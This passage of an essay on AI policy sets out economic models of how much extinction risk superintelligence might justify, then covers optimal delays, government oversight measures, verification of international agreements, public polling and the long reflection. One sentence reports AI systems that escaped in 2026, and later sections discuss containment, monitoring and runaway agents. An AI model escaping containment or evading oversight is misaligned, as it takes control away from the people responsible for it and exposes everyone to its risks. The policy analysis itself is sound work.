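That gives 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 7 if it becomes infinite. A singularity that made everyone infinitely rich would improve each year of life by only a sixth. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level for ever, the gain would justify a risk of 1 − 6/7, or about 14 percent. But at Jones's discount rate, ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would deliver half the gain anyway, which lowers the acceptable risk to about 7 percent.

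The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction worth taking in this model. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | Growth of 10 percent a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10 percent and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

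Longer lives matter so much because extra years do not lose value the way extra goods do. When γ is 2 or more, the case for taking a large risk depends almost entirely on medical gains.

Jones presents the models as a way to see which assumptions matter, and leaves out several considerations that favour caution. Safety research could lower the risk, so waiting might be better than either adopting AI now or giving it up. In the models, the certain death of a tenth of humanity is also as bad as a one in ten chance of extinction, because each individual faces the same odds. Many people think extinction would be worse, since nobody would be left to carry on.

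If AI does not lengthen lives, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk, which falls towards zero as discounting disappears. If AI does lengthen lives, later generations live longer too, and the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent in one of Jones's examples. Part of that increase comes from assuming that birth rates stay the same, so lower death rates make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

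### The interests of people now alive

Bostrom's paper counts only people who already exist. Let L₀ be their average remaining life without superintelligence and L₁ their average remaining life if it goes well. Suppose that launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone at once. Launching gives an average of (1 − x)L₁ years, so it lengthens lives if

(1 − x)L₁ > L₀, which means x < 1 − L₀/L₁

Bostrom takes L₀ to be 40 years. For L₁, he supposes that medicine keeps everyone's annual chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives 1,400 years. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

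An average like this can hide a very high chance of disaster. At a risk just below 97 percent, everyone would very probably die, but the small chance of extremely long lives keeps the average up. Bostrom recognises that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, although the bet is fair under the formula. His later models therefore give less weight to years added to an already long life, and some also discount the future.

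He also considers waiting while AI becomes safer. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best delay is about eight months, and if it starts at 50 percent, the best delay is a little over nine years. In both cases, the delay should end once the risk falls to about 19 percent, because after that more people die during each year of waiting than the safety work can be expected to save. Discounting the future at 3 percent a year lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years.

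Bostrom's more detailed models suggest moving quickly to the point where someone could deploy superintelligence, then pausing for months or a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system, much as Amodei thinks current AI models are worth studying and those of 2023 were not. The advice depends on keeping a finished system contained during the pause, and the systems that escaped in 2026 were much weaker.

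If anti-ageing medicine arrived without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer to build superintelligence. Bostrom imagines becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 percent within five years. A 50-year wait would then lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait does now.

The most important omission is people who might live later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, that AI starts with a 20 percent risk, and that safety work again cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival should wait about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI would be below 1 percent. If the annual risk from other dangers were 1 percent, the best delay would be about eight years. Both delays are far longer than the eight months in Bostrom's basic model.

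Bostrom left future generations for later work, and in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he stresses that other important factors would affect the best overall timing. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Counting only existing people is a contested moral choice but not an unusual one, since most governments give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now.

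### What governments could prepare

Chan and colleagues propose that governments learn what is happening inside AI companies, acquire ways to steer it and prepare society for the effects. Because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal lawmaking, they want governments to prepare these measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. They avoid choosing a date or a maximum risk.

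Governments could require companies to report how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for automated researchers. These figures would improve the estimates of r. Governments could also require companies to report incidents with internal systems and explain how they decide to use a new model more widely. Independent evaluators could test models before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at power plants.

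Governments could try to steer an explosion by making further development conditional on adequate monitoring, or by limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. They could arrange with data centre operators to pause particular research workloads, and require some tests to run on networks with no outside connection. They could also influence the direction of research through prizes, tax incentives or grants of computing power for safety work and neglected diseases.

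These powers would need checks. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favours. They suggest giving each branch of government good AI tools, requiring government AI systems to follow the law, and ensuring citizens can use AI to detect and contest abuses. Other preparations include emergency plans, war games and better medical defences against engineered diseases.

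Most of the list would be useful whether a society intends to stop, slow down or press on. The exception is the conditions on further development, which slow companies down whenever safeguards fall behind. Chan and colleagues do not specify how strict these conditions should be, so people who want development to proceed at very different speeds could all endorse the list.

### Can rivals verify an agreement?

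Large data centres are easy to find, but inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing by looking at the building. The same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and develop a better model in the afternoon. A country that opened its systems fully to a rival's inspectors would also risk giving away its models.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways around this problem, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor chips from outside, and whistleblower programmes. Using several methods together would catch cheating that one of them missed. But developers have yet to build or properly test many of the technologies, and all the methods would need safeguards against abuse. The methods also work better for projects that use thousands of advanced chips than for small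 experiments on algorithms, a limitation that would matter more if a few clever changes could produce large gains.

Verification must be more reliable when one side could gain more by cheating. If progress is slow, a country that discovers a secret project a year late can still respond. In a software explosion, that delay might leave it far behind, so it would want almost perfect monitoring before agreeing to stop.

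Ord is more hopeful than most about an agreement. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports his view that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, though he thinks an immediate deal on self-improving AI may be harder. Today people have to extrapolate to see the danger, but if progress is gradual, the behaviour of existing systems will make it clear. An intelligence explosion would remove much of that warning and make being first more valuable, so countries may find an agreement hardest to reach when they most need one.

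### Companies, governments and publics

Companies still make most of the decisions. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but is voluntary, so an auditor can tell the public that a company broke its promises but cannot make it stop.

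AI developers understand the systems best, but they don't bear the risk in the same proportion as everyone else. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* concludes that it is rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to take greater risks than would be rational for humanity. A company head might gain enormous wealth or power by risking their own life along with billions of others.

Safety research can increase the risk to humanity. Suppose a company will launch a system if the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent or less, and the risk is now 15 percent. A new technique that cuts the risk to 9 percent makes the system safer, but it also causes the company to launch, so humanity faces a 9 percent risk instead of none.

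Commercial pressure adds to the problem, because investors expect a return on the systems that pacing would delay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that xAI had raised $20 billion while their leaders supported pacing. The fundraising doesn't show that the leaders' warnings are insincere.

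The philosopher Émile Torres objects more deeply to letting AI developers choose. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru trace the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, which they link to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that a small, wealthy community is harming other people by pursuing its own idea of utopia. They also say that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and that developers should build tools for well-defined tasks instead.

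An idea's origins do not settle whether it is true, so this history is weak evidence against forecasts of superintelligence or warnings about it. The objection about consent does not depend on this history and applies to anyone who would choose the future on everyone's behalf, including philosophers who would halt AI.

Elected governments have a better claim to decide, and they can bind companies that would ignore a voluntary agreement. But a national government answers only to its own citizens, while a catastrophe would affect everyone. The government may also want AI for the very military advantage that other countries fear.

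Polls suggest that the public is more cautious than AI companies. In a representative Gallup survey of Americans in 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. A poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute the same year found that 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superhuman AI before it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. The institute is a campaigning organisation, and it is easy to support waiting for AI to be "proven safe" when the question doesn't mention what drawbacks waiting might have. The Gallup question did mention slower development as a drawback, but it did not ask about superintelligence.

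In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited and 16 percent were more excited than concerned. These results support a mandate for safety rules much more clearly than one for any particular delay.

A majority vote would also hide large differences in what people have to gain and lose. By Bostrom's formula, if superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 15 years left would break even at a 57 percent risk, and a child with 70 years left at 22 percent. Jones finds a similar division by income. With γ at 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 2 percent, someone with half the average American's consumption would gain from using the AI for a while, but the average American would not. Neither calculation measures what old or poor people want, since many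 of them care about their grandchildren or about humanity's survival.

Only an international body could represent everyone at risk. Altman and Amodei warned the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that AI could endanger everyone, the Associated Press reported. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so the council can restrain AI only if both agree. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI, which can inform governments but cannot restrict companies.

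Direct talks between the two leading AI powers may therefore matter more. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. These measures are much less than an agreement to slow down. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The demand that China not catch up makes that reading easy to defend in Beijing, even if the demand is sincere. An incident channel could still build some trust, because both governments can benefit from a warning about runaway agents without agreeing on who should lead.

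### Time to reflect

Ord proposes in *The Precipice* (2020) that once humanity has brought existential risk down, it should take time to work out what kind of future it wants before making choices it cannot undo. He and MacAskill call this period the *long reflection*, and it might last centuries. Present generations have probably made moral mistakes, as earlier ones did, and anyone who locked in today's values would lock in those mistakes too.

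Waiting could lose very little in the very long run. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of it out of reach each year, so a thousand years of reflection would lose about one part in five million. People would not have to give up medicine or ordinary progress in the meantime, since the proposal is to postpone permanent choices. But technologies that made such choices possible would have to wait, and Ord's estimate does not include the loss to people who died before those technologies arrived.

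The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He argued that preventing everyone on Earth and in space from making irreversible choices would require a government strong enough to suppress competition everywhere. Such a government might never give up its power. People might also grow used to the arrangement and reject change when the time came, which would cause the lock-in that the period was meant to prevent.

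Hanson's objection is much stronger against a single worldwide reflection than against smaller ways of postponing permanent decisions. Countries could put expiry dates on treaties about resources in space, or on the first laws about the rights of digital minds, without setting up a world government. Good public reasoning would also help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that if AI improves a society's collective reasoning, its leaders are less likely to mishandle other challenges through ignorance or manipulation. These measures would not stop a country determined to impose its values by force, but they would prevent some permanent choices that people might otherwise make by accident, in a hurry or because nobody had set a date for a review.
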